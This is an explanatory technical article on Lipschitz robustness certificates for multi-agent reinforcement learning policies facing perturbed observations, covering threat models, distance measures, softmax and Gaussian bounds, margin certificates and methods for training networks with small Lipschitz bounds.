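# Lipschitz certificates for multi-agent reinforcement learning policies under perturbed observations

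## What is being guaranteed, to which agents, and against what?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents to act in a shared environment by rewarding the results of their actions. Each agent follows a policy, a rule that turns what the agent observes into probabilities over its possible actions. Here the policy is a neural network, whose output can change sharply when its input changes slightly. A Lipschitz certificate is a proved limit on how much the action probabilities can change when the observation changes by at most a given amount. Robustness certificates were first developed for classifiers, which make a single prediction, whereas agents make a long series of decisions, and in a team each agent's decisions change the situation the others face.

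Suppose four robots are crossing a warehouse floor, and each sees only the cells around it. If one robot's sensor reports an obstacle in an empty cell, that robot may step aside, block a neighbour and jam the aisle. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, Ahmed (2026) simulated four similar robots on an 8×8 grid, all controlled by one trained network. With accurate observations, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals in time, compared with 2.5% in the worst of 21 attacked settings. Ahmed's attacker altered every robot's observations, so the 2.5% figure does not show the effect of one faulty sensor.

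In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) attacked one member of a five-unit team in the video game StarCraft II. They first trained an adversarial policy to find which actions by that unit, a "Stalker", would hurt the team most. Then they altered the Stalker's observation until its own network chose those actions. The team's average reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and it won none of its 100 games. (Without an attack, its win rate was 98.9% according to the abstract and 99.80% according to the results table.) The Stalker typically wandered off and hid until its team was nearly beaten. Much of the damage came from the team's dependence on each member, since the team won only 3.4% of its games when the Stalker acted at random.

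Later papers found the same weakness. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) repeats the set-up with a newer attack, which again reduced both the reward and the win rate. In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025), win rates on three StarCraft maps fell from 84–100% to 0–47%, although some of the attacks it compares control an agent outright.

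### The game and its players

The usual mathematical model is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s. At each step, every agent picks an action and receives a reward. The game then moves to a new state drawn at random, with probabilities that depend on the old state and all the agents' actions. Each agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ is below 1.

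An agent rarely sees the full state. It receives a local observation, such as the 5×5 window of cells around each of Ahmed's robots. Many systems let the agents pool information during training and then have each one act on its own information alone, which researchers call decentralised execution. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes the resulting joint policy as a product:

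π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × π₂(a₂ | h₂) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ)

Here hᵢ is what agent i has seen and done so far, and aᵢ is its action. A false reading on one robot therefore alters that robot's factor and no other at that moment. The rest of the team feels the error only afterwards, once the robot has moved. (If the robots send each other messages, the error can travel faster.)

Amato conditions each factor on a whole history because a policy that uses only the latest observation can do arbitrarily worse. Most work on certificates treats the policy as a function of one observation. For a network with memory, earlier perturbed observations remain part of the current input, so a certificate has to account for them too.

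When all agents share one reward, the game is cooperative. If each agent also has only a local view, Amato calls the game a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. In a purely competitive game, one player's gain is another's loss. Many real settings mix cooperation and competition. Most certified results concern single agents or small cooperative teams.

### What the attacker may change

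In this literature, the attacker can only replace the observation oᵢ of an attacked agent with oᵢ + δᵢ, where the size of δᵢ is at most the perturbation budget ε. The true state does not change, so a false obstacle in one robot's observation does not block other robots. The model does not cover attacks that seize an agent's controls or move walls.

Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe the team version of the problem, in which the attacker perturbs the observations of some agents and the others receive clean observations. Zhu and colleagues choose the attacked agents at random, while Lin and colleagues fixed one Stalker in advance. Zhou and Liu, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, search at every step for the agents whose mistakes would harm the team most. A guarantee for a team has to specify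 how many agents the attacker can perturb. The attacker's knowledge matters less. Zhu and colleagues assume full access to the networks, but a certificate covers every δᵢ within the budget, however the attacker found it.

The size of a perturbation can be measured by its ℓ2 norm or its ℓ∞ norm. Suppose an attacker changes an observation from (0.50, 0.20) to (0.53, 0.16), so the changes are +0.03 and −0.04. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of the change, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one number, 0.04. If the ℓ∞ norm is limited to ε, the attacker can change every number by ε at once, but if the ℓ2 norm is limited to ε, the squares of the changes can add up to at most ε².

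A value of ε means little unless its norm is specified. The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms nearly agree for an observation of two numbers, but the Stalker's observation has 96. Changing each of them by 0.05 is a change of 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and of 0.05 × √96 ≈ 0.49 in the ℓ2 norm.

Lin and colleagues used another measure, the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes. Their strongest attack changed the Stalker's observation by 8.33 on average, where each feature ranges from −1 to 1. Spread evenly, that would be under 0.09 per feature. But the method alters features two at a time, so it probably changed a few of them by a large amount, which a small ℓ∞ budget would forbid. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a team can collapse through one member's observations, but weaker evidence about the effect of slight errors.

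### How far a policy moves

Suppose this change of 0.03 and −0.04 shifts a robot's probabilities of going left, going right and waiting from (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) to (0.60, 0.25, 0.15).

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. Here that event is "left", and the distance is 0.10. Half the sum of the absolute differences, (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2, gives the same answer. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The false reading therefore raises the probability of any mishap that depends on this one choice of action by at most ten percentage points. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) does not halve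 the sum, so its constants are twice as large for the same policy.

KL divergence weighs the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of each action by the first of them:

0.70 ln(0.70/0.60) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.25) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) ≈ 0.023

KL divergence has no upper limit, and it depends on the order of the two distributions (reversing them here gives 0.024). It is useful for teams because it adds up over independent agents, so if two robots undergo this same shift, the divergence of their joint distribution is exactly double. Pinsker's inequality says that total variation is at most √(KL/2), which is 0.107 in this example, compared with the true value of 0.10.

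The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For f(x) = 3x, it is 3. For a policy, the change in output is a distance between action distributions, measured here by total variation. The robot's action distribution moved by 0.10 when its observation moved by 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm, so L is at least 2 in that norm. The same change in observation is 0.04 in the ℓ∞ norm, so L is at least 2.5 in that norm.

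Measurements like these give only a lower bound on L, because the policy may be steeper somewhere nobody measured. A certificate needs a Lipschitz bound, which is a computable number that is provably at least as large as L. Such bounds are often loose. If the robot's true constant were 2 and the best provable bound were 6, the certificate for ε = 0.05 would allow a movement of 0.30, three times the true maximum of 0.10. A bound of 20 would allow a movement of 1, which makes the certificate vacuous because total variation never exceeds 1.

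### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) turned this threat into the formal model that later work extends. The model starts with a Markov decision process, which is a Markov game with one player, and gives each state s a set B(s) of permitted false readings. An adversary ν selects one of these readings, ν(s). The agent draws its action from π(· | ν(s)), but the environment transitions from the true state s. The paper's example is a car that plans its route from a slightly wrong GPS position and drives into a wall. If B(s) contains everything within ε of s, the model matches the budget described above.

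Older models do not quite match this setting. In a partially observable decision process, observation errors follow fixed probabilities, whereas this adversary picks the worst error for the policy at hand. In a robust decision process, the environment's dynamics vary while the agent observes the true state. In a two-player game, the opponent's moves change the true state, which this adversary cannot do directly.

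Zhang and colleagues show how to compute the value that any fixed policy retains under the worst adversary, using much the same iteration that evaluates a policy in an ordinary decision process. They also show that an optimal policy need not exist, giving a three-state example in which no policy is best from every state at once. In that example, the policy that is best under unperturbed observations earns no reward because the adversary always reports the wrong state, while a policy that acts at random ignores the reports and still earns some. This does not undermine certificates, which concern policies that are already trained.

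Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, extend the state-adversarial model to teams and give every agent its own adversary. In their example, the agents must spread out to cover several landmarks, but false observations send them the wrong way and one landmark stays uncovered. If the adversaries follow a fixed rule, the game reduces to a Dec-POMDP. If they adapt to the agents, an optimal joint policy may not exist, as in the single-agent case. A robust Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no agent or adversary can gain by changing its own policy alone, may not exist either. When states and actions are finite, however, there is a policy that maximises the expected value under the worst adversaries. Zhou and Liu adapt the model to agents that act on local histories, with only some of them under attack.

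### Proofs and tests

An experimental attack tries only some of the permitted disturbances. A failure shows that the team is breakable, but a team that holds may still fail under a better attack. Ahmed's results vary widely with the choice of attack. Ahmed attributes the 2.5% figure to a one-step attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20. In a separate check with the same budget, a ten-step attack repeated from five random starting points left the same unprotected network at 72.5%, though the extra steps and starts should make an attack stronger. Moving from one starting point to five lowered the measured success rates by 3 to 8 points.

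A certificate is a proved statement about every disturbance within the budget. Certificates that rely on random sampling hold with a stated confidence, and the others hold with certainty. The policy a certificate covers may not be the one that is deployed. Ahmed computes certificates for a smoothed policy, which takes the network's most frequent choice over many noisy copies of the observation. The robots run the unsmoothed network, so Ahmed treats the certificate as a sanity check.

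### Four different promises

In these papers, "robust" can mean at least four things: the action distribution changes little, the chosen action stays the same, the expected reward falls little, or the team stays safe. A Lipschitz bound directly guarantees the first. If the policy has Lipschitz bound L, a disturbance of size ε changes an attacked agent's action distribution by at most L × ε. Each of the other claims needs a further argument.

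Many agents take the action with the highest probability or score instead of sampling one. Whether an attack can change that action depends on its lead over the others. Suppose a certificate guarantees that no action's probability moves by more than 0.10. If the probabilities are (0.70, 0.20, 0.10), the first action, "left", keeps at least 0.60 and no other action exceeds 0.30, so the choice stays the same. If they are (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), the same certificate permits a switch. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, therefore certify the action separately. They compute a certified radius at each state, and any disturbance smaller than that radius provably leaves the action unchanged. *Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this for each agent in a team and takes the smallest radius as the team's, so agents with radii of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.25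 make a team with a radius of 0.10. This guarantee has no clear meaning for an agent that samples its actions, because two draws can differ even without an attack.

Reward depends on the whole run of decisions, and a changed action may have no effect on it or may lose the game. Lin and colleagues compared two attacks on the Stalker and found that the one that forced its target action slightly less often did more damage, because it targeted worse actions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a small change in the policy's action distribution, measured in total variation, causes only a limited loss of reward, but the multiplier in their bound grows steeply as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Wu and colleagues certify reward separately, using different algorithms to compute a lower bound on the total reward of a perturbed run. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning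 under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) continues this work and finds that training agents to avoid risk generally raised the certified bound, especially at large perturbation budgets, but that too much caution lowered it again.

An attack can make a team unsafe without lowering its reward. Zhu and colleagues attacked a six-agent team in a simulated hand-manipulation task, trained with a method that limits a separate safety cost. With three agents under attack and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, the safety cost rose from 0.0 to 21.4. The reward went from 618.7 to 626.6, a difference well inside its normal spread, so monitoring the reward alone would not have revealed the attack. Another attack with the same budget and number of victims tried to change the agents' actions as much as possible but produced no safety cost, so the size of the change in actions is a poor guide to the danger. To bound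 the safety cost using a Lipschitz constant, Zhu and colleagues also need a limit on how strongly one agent can affect that cost and the highest probability with which any joint action leads to an unsafe state.

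## How does a bound on a network become a bound on an agent's action probabilities?

The examples so far took the policy's Lipschitz bound as given. For a single agent, the certificate computes this bound by splitting the network into two stages, bounding each separately, and multiplying the results. In the first stage, the network's layers turn the observation into a few numbers. If the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions, these numbers are the logits, one raw score per action. If it acts on a continuous scale, for instance by setting the force of a motor, they are the coordinates of an average action. In the second stage, an output step turns the numbers into a probability distribution over actions.

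### Multiplying the layers

A standard layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a fixed vector b, and applies a simple function, the activation, to each resulting number. If two inputs x and y enter the layer, b cancels in the comparison and the results differ by W(x − y). The spectral norm of W, its largest singular value, is the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector in the ℓ2 norm. The usual activations cannot add to this. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and the S-shaped function tanh both have a slope of at most 1. A layer therefore stretches a difference by at most its spectral norm, and a stack of K layers by at most the product:

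L = ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_K‖

If a network has two layers with norms 2 and 1.5, then L = 2 × 1.5 = 3. An observation error of 0.05 in the ℓ2 norm therefore moves the logits, or the average action, by at most 0.15. The examples below use these numbers.

In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known Lipschitz bounds, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe the product of the layers' norms as easy to compute but typically far too pessimistic. The product assumes that consecutive layers stretch the same direction most. Suppose the first layer doubles the first of two numbers and shrinks the second to a tenth, while the second layer shrinks the first number to a tenth and multiplies the second by 1.5. The norms are 2 and 1.5, so L = 3, but the whole network never stretches anything by more than a factor of 0.2. Each extra layer adds another factor to the product, which makes the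 problem worse. Brau and colleagues also exclude attention layers from the rule that standard networks have a finite Lipschitz constant.

Pedley and colleagues use an even larger number. They replace each spectral norm with the smaller of two substitutes: the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared weights, and the geometric mean of the matrix's largest absolute column sum and row sum. Deleting a weight can't increase either substitute, and their pruning theorem requires this. But both can be much larger than the spectral norm. For example, their hidden layers are 256 units wide, and a 256 × 256 matrix with entries of ±1/16 and mutually perpendicular rows has a spectral norm of 1, because it leaves the length of every vector unchanged, while both substitutes equal 16.

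Pedley and colleagues prove their result for ℓ2 perturbations but run their attacks with ℓ∞ budgets, so a certificate for their experiments would need a conversion. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that observes 11 numbers, the ℓ∞ budget of 0.075 becomes an ℓ2 budget of 0.075 × √11 ≈ 0.25. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2025) avoid the conversion in *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization*, where they train policies to imitate an expert's recorded actions. They take the largest absolute row sum of each weight matrix and multiply these together. The product bounds how much the network's output can change relative to a change in its input, with both changes measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

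### Gaussian policies

An agent with continuous actions often draws them from a normal distribution whose mean comes from the network and whose covariance Σ is fixed. Take one action dimension with standard deviation σ, and suppose the false reading moves the mean by d. The old and new distributions are bell curves of the same width, and they cross halfway between their centres. The event that separates them best is "the action falls on the old curve's side of the crossing". The difference in its probability equals the area under a standard bell curve between −d/(2σ) and d/(2σ). That strip has width d/σ, and the curve is at most 1/√(2π) high, so:

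total variation ≤ d / (σ√(2π))

With several action dimensions, the worst case is a shift in the direction with the least noise. The variance in that direction is the smallest eigenvalue λ_min of the covariance matrix Σ, so the constant is 1/√(2πλ_min). Pedley and colleagues state the same constant.

In the running example, the mean moves by at most 0.15. With σ = 0.5, total variation is at most 0.15 / 1.253 ≈ 0.12. The exact value is 0.119, so this step is nearly tight, and the Lipschitz constant L is the source of any serious looseness. Pedley and colleagues give their simulated robots much less noise, with σ = 0.1. The shift is then multiplied by about 4, so a shift of 0.15 would give a bound of 0.60 (the exact value is 0.55).

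This all assumes that the covariance stays fixed. Some networks output the noise level as well as the mean, so a false reading can change both. For one-dimensional Gaussians, *Approximating the Total Variation Distance between Gaussians* (2025) quotes an upper bound on the total variation distance equal to half the shift in the mean, measured in standard deviations of one of the distributions, plus 1.5 times the relative change in variance. If the mean moves by 0.15 while σ rises from 0.5 to 0.55, this bound is 0.47, although the true distance is below 0.17. For several dimensions, according to *The total variation distance between high-dimensional Gaussians with the same mean* (2018), no general closed formula is known, only upper and lower bounds within a constant factor of each other.

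Wu, Jin and colleagues reach a different Gaussian constant, and their derivation contains a mistake. They use the KL divergence itself as an upper bound on total variation, but for small shifts it is smaller than the total variation. In the running example, the KL divergence is 0.045 and the total variation is 0.119. Pinsker's inequality gives a valid bound of 0.15. Their final constant also grows with the noise, when it should shrink. These errors don't affect their experiments, which use no Gaussian policies.

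### Softmax policies

For a fixed list of actions, the softmax function gives action i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the z's are the logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the relevant measure is the spread of the logit changes, the largest change minus the smallest. The spread is 0.2 if three logits change by +0.1, 0 and −0.1, and 0 if all three rise by 5.

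To see how the spread limits total variation, pick any set A of actions and let p be its total probability. Now slide the logits steadily from their old values to their new ones over one unit of time. Differentiating the softmax formula shows that p changes at the rate

p(1 − p) × (average logit change inside A − average logit change outside A)

where each average weights the actions by their current probabilities. The difference in the second bracket cannot exceed the spread, and p(1 − p) cannot exceed 1/4. Over the whole slide, p therefore changes by at most a quarter of the spread. Since this holds for every set A, total variation is at most spread/4.

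*Hyperbolic contractivity and the Hilbert metric on probability measures* (2023) proves a slightly sharper bound, with tanh(spread/4) in place of spread/4. Somasundaram, Guille-Escuret and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Softmax at the Limits of Muon*, prove that no tighter bound is possible from the logit changes alone. Their worst case is a policy in which two closely matched actions hold nearly all the probability. The two bounds are nearly equal for small changes, and the tanh version has the minor advantage of never exceeding 1.

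However, the layers bound the ℓ2 norm of the logit changes, not their spread. If a is the largest change and b the smallest, the spread is a − b, which is at most √2 × √(a² + b²). Since √(a² + b²) is at most the ℓ2 norm of all the changes, the spread is at most √2 times that norm, and the constant for softmax is √2/4 ≈ 0.354. In the running example, total variation is at most 0.354 × 0.15 ≈ 0.053.

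Pedley and colleagues give 1/4 for this constant, also in the ℓ2 norm, but an example with two actions shows that this is too small. When the logits change from (0, 0), where each action has probability 0.5, to (t, −t), the ℓ2 norm of the change is √2 × t, so their bound on the total variation is about 0.354t. The actual total variation is tanh(t)/2, which is close to 0.5t when t is small. At t = 0.1, it is 0.0498, but their bound is 0.0354. Certificates that use 1/4 are therefore too optimistic by a factor of up to √2.

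Their proof cites the result that the log-partition function, the logarithm of the sum of exponentials, is 1/4-smooth. Softmax is the gradient of that function, so this would give softmax a Lipschitz constant of 1/4. But 1/4 is only the steepest slope of one action's probability against its own logit. When one logit rises while another falls, the two effects add up. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that the correct constant is 1/2 in every ℓp norm, if the same norm measures both logits and probabilities, and rejects an earlier claim of 1/4 from a 2022 paper on transformers. Total variation is half the ℓ1 distance between the probabilities, so 1/4 is the right constant for total variation when the ℓ1 norm measures the logits, but their proof uses a different norm.

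Multiplying the softmax bounds of Pedley and colleagues by √2 corrects them. Their pruning theorem still holds because the constant is the same before and after pruning. Their experiments use Gaussian policies rather than softmax ones.

Wu, Jin and colleagues bound every entry of the softmax derivative by 1, so their softmax constants grow with the number of actions m. These constants are valid but larger than necessary. The (t, −t) example shows that none of the constants in the middle column below can be smaller.

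| Norm of the logit change | Total variation is at most this multiple | Published multiple |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 1/4 | m/2 (Wu, Jin and colleagues), valid but loose |
| ℓ2 | √2/4 ≈ 0.354 | 1/4 (Pedley and colleagues), too small |
| ℓ∞ | 1/2 | m²/2 (Wu, Jin and colleagues), valid but loose |

With four actions, m²/2 is 8, which is sixteen times the necessary value, so an agent with a true bound of 0.05 would receive a certificate of 0.80.

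The average change in the logits can be small even when an action's probability changes a lot, so it cannot replace the spread. Somasundaram and colleagues construct such a case, which can be illustrated with 1,000 equally likely actions. If one logit rises by 6.9 and the others stay the same, the root-mean-square change over all logits is only 0.22, but the probability of that action rises from 0.1% to 50%.

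### When the chosen action cannot change

The same spread also settles whether an attack can change the top-scoring action. Suppose the top action leads the runner-up by some amount in logits. To overtake it, a rival has to gain that amount, and no action can gain more on another than the spread. Since the spread is at most √2 × L × ε, the top action is safe whenever

lead > √2 × L × ε

In the running example, the threshold is 1.414 × 3 × 0.05 ≈ 0.21. The certified radius is the lead divided by √2 × L. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) proves this rule for classifiers, and it applies unchanged to policies. If the budget and the Lipschitz constant are both measured in the ℓ∞ norm, 2 replaces √2. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the rule is tight, meaning that no larger radius can be proved from the lead and the Lipschitz constant alone.

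Under softmax, the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the warehouse robot with action probabilities (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) has a logit lead of ln(0.70/0.20) ≈ 1.25. With L = 3, its certified radius is about 0.30, six times the perturbation budget of 0.05. With probabilities (0.36, 0.34, 0.30), the lead is 0.057 and the radius is 0.013, so the certificate does not cover the budget.

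The margin rule can certify that an agent's top action won't change even when a bound on total variation cannot. For example, an agent with dozens of actions might give the two likeliest probabilities of 0.04 and 0.03. These differ by only 0.01, so the total variation bound of 0.053 allows them to switch order. But the logit lead is ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29, which is above 0.21, so the top action provably stays the same.

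A stable action may still be a bad one. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong at some input, the certificate guarantees that it stays wrong throughout the certified neighbourhood. Similarly, if a robot heads for a shelf when its sensors work, and that action's score leads the others by enough, it will head for the same shelf when the sensors are slightly off, whether or not it is the right one.

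### Temperature and noise

A more awkward defect of the total variation certificate is that anyone can improve it without improving the agent. Many policies divide their logits by a temperature T before applying softmax. This also divides every logit change by T, so the certificate becomes √2 × L × ε / (4T). At T = 10, the certificate in the running example drops from 0.053 to 0.0053.

Suppose a robot has logits of 2 for the good action and 0 for the bad one. Raising the softmax temperature T from 1 to 10 makes the certified bound ten times tighter, but it also lowers the probability of the good action from 88% to 55%. The robot then takes the bad action 45% of the time, even without an attack.

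Nair measured how temperature (T) affects policies for two standard control tasks, balancing a pole (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Nair added small random changes to the logits at 25,000 states and recorded how far the action probabilities moved. Sensitivity rose in proportion to 1/T. In CartPole with T = 1/4, the highest reported ratio of probability change to logit change was 1.9996, and the theoretical limit is 2. Because these tests changed the logits directly instead of the observations, they confirm the output step of the chain but don't test the layers before it.

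Adding noise also tightens a Gaussian policy's certificate. Raising σ from 0.5 to 5 cuts the certificate from 0.12 to 0.012, but the noise then affects the action far more than the network's output does. A policy that picks actions uniformly at random ignores its observation, so its Lipschitz constant is 0 and its certified total variation is 0 for every budget. A certified total variation therefore means little without the reward the policy earns on clean observations, measured at the same temperature or noise level.

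Dividing all logits by T does not change the margin certificate's radius, because it divides both the lead and L by T.

### Policies without randomness

As the temperature T approaches 0, softmax puts all its probability on the top-scoring action, and the constant √2 × L / (4T) grows without limit. For a policy that always takes its top-scoring action, the total variation between the action distributions at two observations is 0 if the action is the same and 1 if it differs. Where two actions tie, an arbitrarily small change in the observation can move the total variation from 0 to 1, so no finite Lipschitz constant can hold, however the bound is proved.

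When the actions are discrete, such as left, right and wait, the margin certificate is the natural replacement. *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (Nie, Ji and colleagues, 2024) uses it for single agents in control tasks and video games. The policy takes the action with the highest score, and the scores come from a network with L = 1 in the ℓ∞ norm, so the certified radius is half the gap between the top two scores. If the radius is at least ε at every state, the agent loses no reward, which is a stronger guarantee than any bound on total variation can give.

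The guarantee can rarely hold at every state, because the action scores change continuously with the observation. Somewhere between an observation at which the robot goes left and one at which it goes right, the two scores must be equal, and near that point the higher score's lead is close to zero. If observations vary over a continuous range, only a policy that always chooses the same action has a positive certified radius everywhere. In practice, the guarantee covers states where the lead is large, so its usefulness depends on how often the agent reaches states where the lead is small.

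Continuous actions need a different distance, because total variation ignores how far apart two actions are. If a false reading changes a deterministic policy's steering angle from 0.30 to 0.31, the total variation is 1, the same as for a much larger change. Wu, Jin and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. For two deterministic policies, it is the distance between their actions, here 0.01. A Lipschitz bound on the network is then also a Lipschitz bound on the policy, with no output step in between. In the running example, the action moves by at most 3 × 0.05 = 0.15.

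Bounding lost reward with the Wasserstein distance requires stronger assumptions about the environment than total variation does. A limit on total variation bounds the change in probability of every event, however the rewards are arranged. A limit on the Wasserstein distance only keeps the new action near the old one, and nearby actions can have very different outcomes. To turn this limit into a bound on lost reward, Wu, Jin and colleagues have to assume that rewards and transitions are themselves Lipschitz, so that similar actions have similar consequences. That assumption may not hold for collisions and other sudden events. The Wasserstein distance also doesn't help when a policy chooses from a discrete set of actions. If every pair of different actions is one unit apart, it equals total variation and makes the same jump.

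### Global and local bounds

All the bounds on L so far are global, meaning each holds for every pair of possible observations. A certificate at one observation only needs a bound that holds for observations within ε of it. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) defines the local Lipschitz constant as the smallest bound that holds on a chosen region. It is never larger than the global constant and can be far smaller. For example, 3 × ReLU(x) has a global constant of 3, but its local constant around x = −1 is 0 because its output there is always 0.

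Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large network. Splittgerber's algorithm uses the fact that a ReLU network is linear on each of many regions, where a single matrix describes it. The Lipschitz constant is the largest norm among these matrices. The algorithm repeatedly splits the observation space and discards any part that provably cannot contain the matrix with the largest norm. In the worst case the running time grows exponentially, but a user who stops the algorithm early still gets valid upper and lower bounds on the constant.

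Other methods give up exactness for speed. One family finds a bound by solving a large optimisation problem over matrices, which scales poorly with network size. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) breaks that problem into smaller ones and uses information about the region around the input. In experiments, it ran much faster and produced significantly tighter bounds than global methods. Some local values are only estimates, so they cannot certify a bound. For example, CLEVER, described in *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025), samples gradients at random points near the input and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest.

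Pedley and colleagues propose a local bound that looks much simpler. It takes the network's Jacobian at the observation, the matrix of slopes of each output against each input, and adds a correction for how quickly those slopes can change nearby. The correction assumes that the slopes change smoothly. They also allow ReLU networks and call the bound exact for them, but a ReLU network's slopes jump. For 3 × ReLU(x), the earlier example, the slope is 0 at x = −0.01 and nearby, so the formula without a correction gives a bound of 0 on the change in output. Yet increasing the input by 0.05 moves it to 0.04 and raises the output from 0 to 0.12. The bound is sound for smooth activations such as tanh, provided someone also proves a limit on the correction and replaces the softmax constant.

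The bound can be tightened at a given observation with no computation beyond running the network. The factor p(1 − p) in the softmax derivation reaches 1/4 only when an event has probability 0.5, and the logarithm of any event's odds, p/(1 − p), changes by at most the spread. If an agent takes one action with probability 0.99 and the spread is at most 0.21, that probability cannot fall below 0.987. Total variation is then at most about 0.0024, less than a twentieth of the general figure of 0.053. Near most observations, a confident policy's action probabilities therefore change much less than the global constant implies. The risk is greatest where two choices are closely matched.

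A deployed agent receives an observation that an attacker may have altered by up to ε. The true observation therefore lies within ε of the received one, so the agent can compute its lead from what it receives. If that lead exceeds √2 × L × ε, the agent would have taken the same action on the true observation. This check takes one comparison with a global L, but with a local L the agent has to compute a new bound at every step.

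Wu, Jin and colleagues choose the global Lipschitz constant because certifying the whole policy with local constants would require one at every state, which they consider intractable. They accept that a large global constant does not prove that a policy is fragile. The advantage is that a designer can keep the product of layer norms small while the network trains.

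## How are policy networks with small Lipschitz bounds made?

If every layer of a network is kept at norm at most 1 throughout training, the product of the norms also stays at most 1. To get a bound of L instead, the designer multiplies the observation by √L before the first layer and the output by √L after the last. Most constructions use this approach and differ in how they keep each layer's norm at most 1.

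A useful certificate requires a large lead for the top action as well as a small Lipschitz bound, because the certified radius depends on both. Brau and colleagues point out that a network trained without regard to this lead can give certified radii that are correct but close to zero. A common remedy is a hinge loss, which adds a penalty whenever the right action's lead is below √2 × L × ε.

### Spectral normalisation

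Spectral normalisation stores an unconstrained matrix A, and the layer uses W = A/ρ, where ρ is A's largest singular value. Power iteration estimates ρ by taking a random vector v and repeatedly multiplying it by A, then by Aᵀ, and rescaling the result to length 1. The length of Av approaches ρ. *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2025) applies spectral normalisation to a walking robot and finds that even one iteration gives a fairly accurate estimate.

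That shortcut is risky for a certificate. The length of Av never exceeds ρ, so an unfinished iteration tends to underestimate ρ and leave W with a norm slightly above 1. If the estimates were 5% too low in each of four layers, the product of the layers' norms would be 1.23 instead of 1. A certificate therefore needs accurate norms of the final weights. The humanoid paper instead measured the policy's gradients during training and found them within the intended limit, which does not prove that the policy always stays within it.

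Spectral normalisation also makes networks smoother than the bound requires. If A has singular values 5, 1 and 0.5, then W has singular values 1, 0.2 and 0.1. A change that is scaled by 0.2 in each of four layers shrinks to 0.0016 of its original size, so the network may barely respond to it.

Orthogonal layers avoid this because all their singular values equal 1. The Cayley transform makes an orthogonal matrix W from any square matrix P by setting S = P − Pᵀ and W = (I − S)(I + S)⁻¹, so W stays orthogonal however training changes P. Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) require less computation because they only divide each column i of a weight matrix A by the square root of the sum of absolute values in row i of AᵀA.

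### Tighter bounds after training

The product of layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant when successive layers stretch different directions or when units cancel each other. For example, a network might have one input x and two hidden units that each compute ReLU(x), with output weights +1 and −1. Its output is always 0, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. But each weight matrix has norm √2, so the product is 2.

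A better bound uses the fact that the slope of ReLU always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the input changes by d and the two units' outputs change by p and q. Then p(d − p) and q(d − q) cannot be negative. Since

d² − (p − q)² = (d − p − q)² + 2p(d − p) + 2q(d − q),

and nothing on the right is negative, the output change p − q is never larger than d. This proves a bound of 1, half the product.

LipSDP, which Mahyar Fazlyab and colleagues introduced in 2019, automates this kind of proof. It finds a multiplier for each hidden unit, like the 2s above, that together prove the smallest bound. The search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation over matrices with no negative eigenvalues. LipSDP cannot reach the true value of 0 here, because it allows one unit to respond fully while an identical unit does not respond at all.

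An implementation should use one multiplier per unit. The 2019 paper also offered a version with more general multipliers that was supposed to be tighter, but Wang and Manchester (2023), in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks*, warn that this version is invalid and cite a counterexample.

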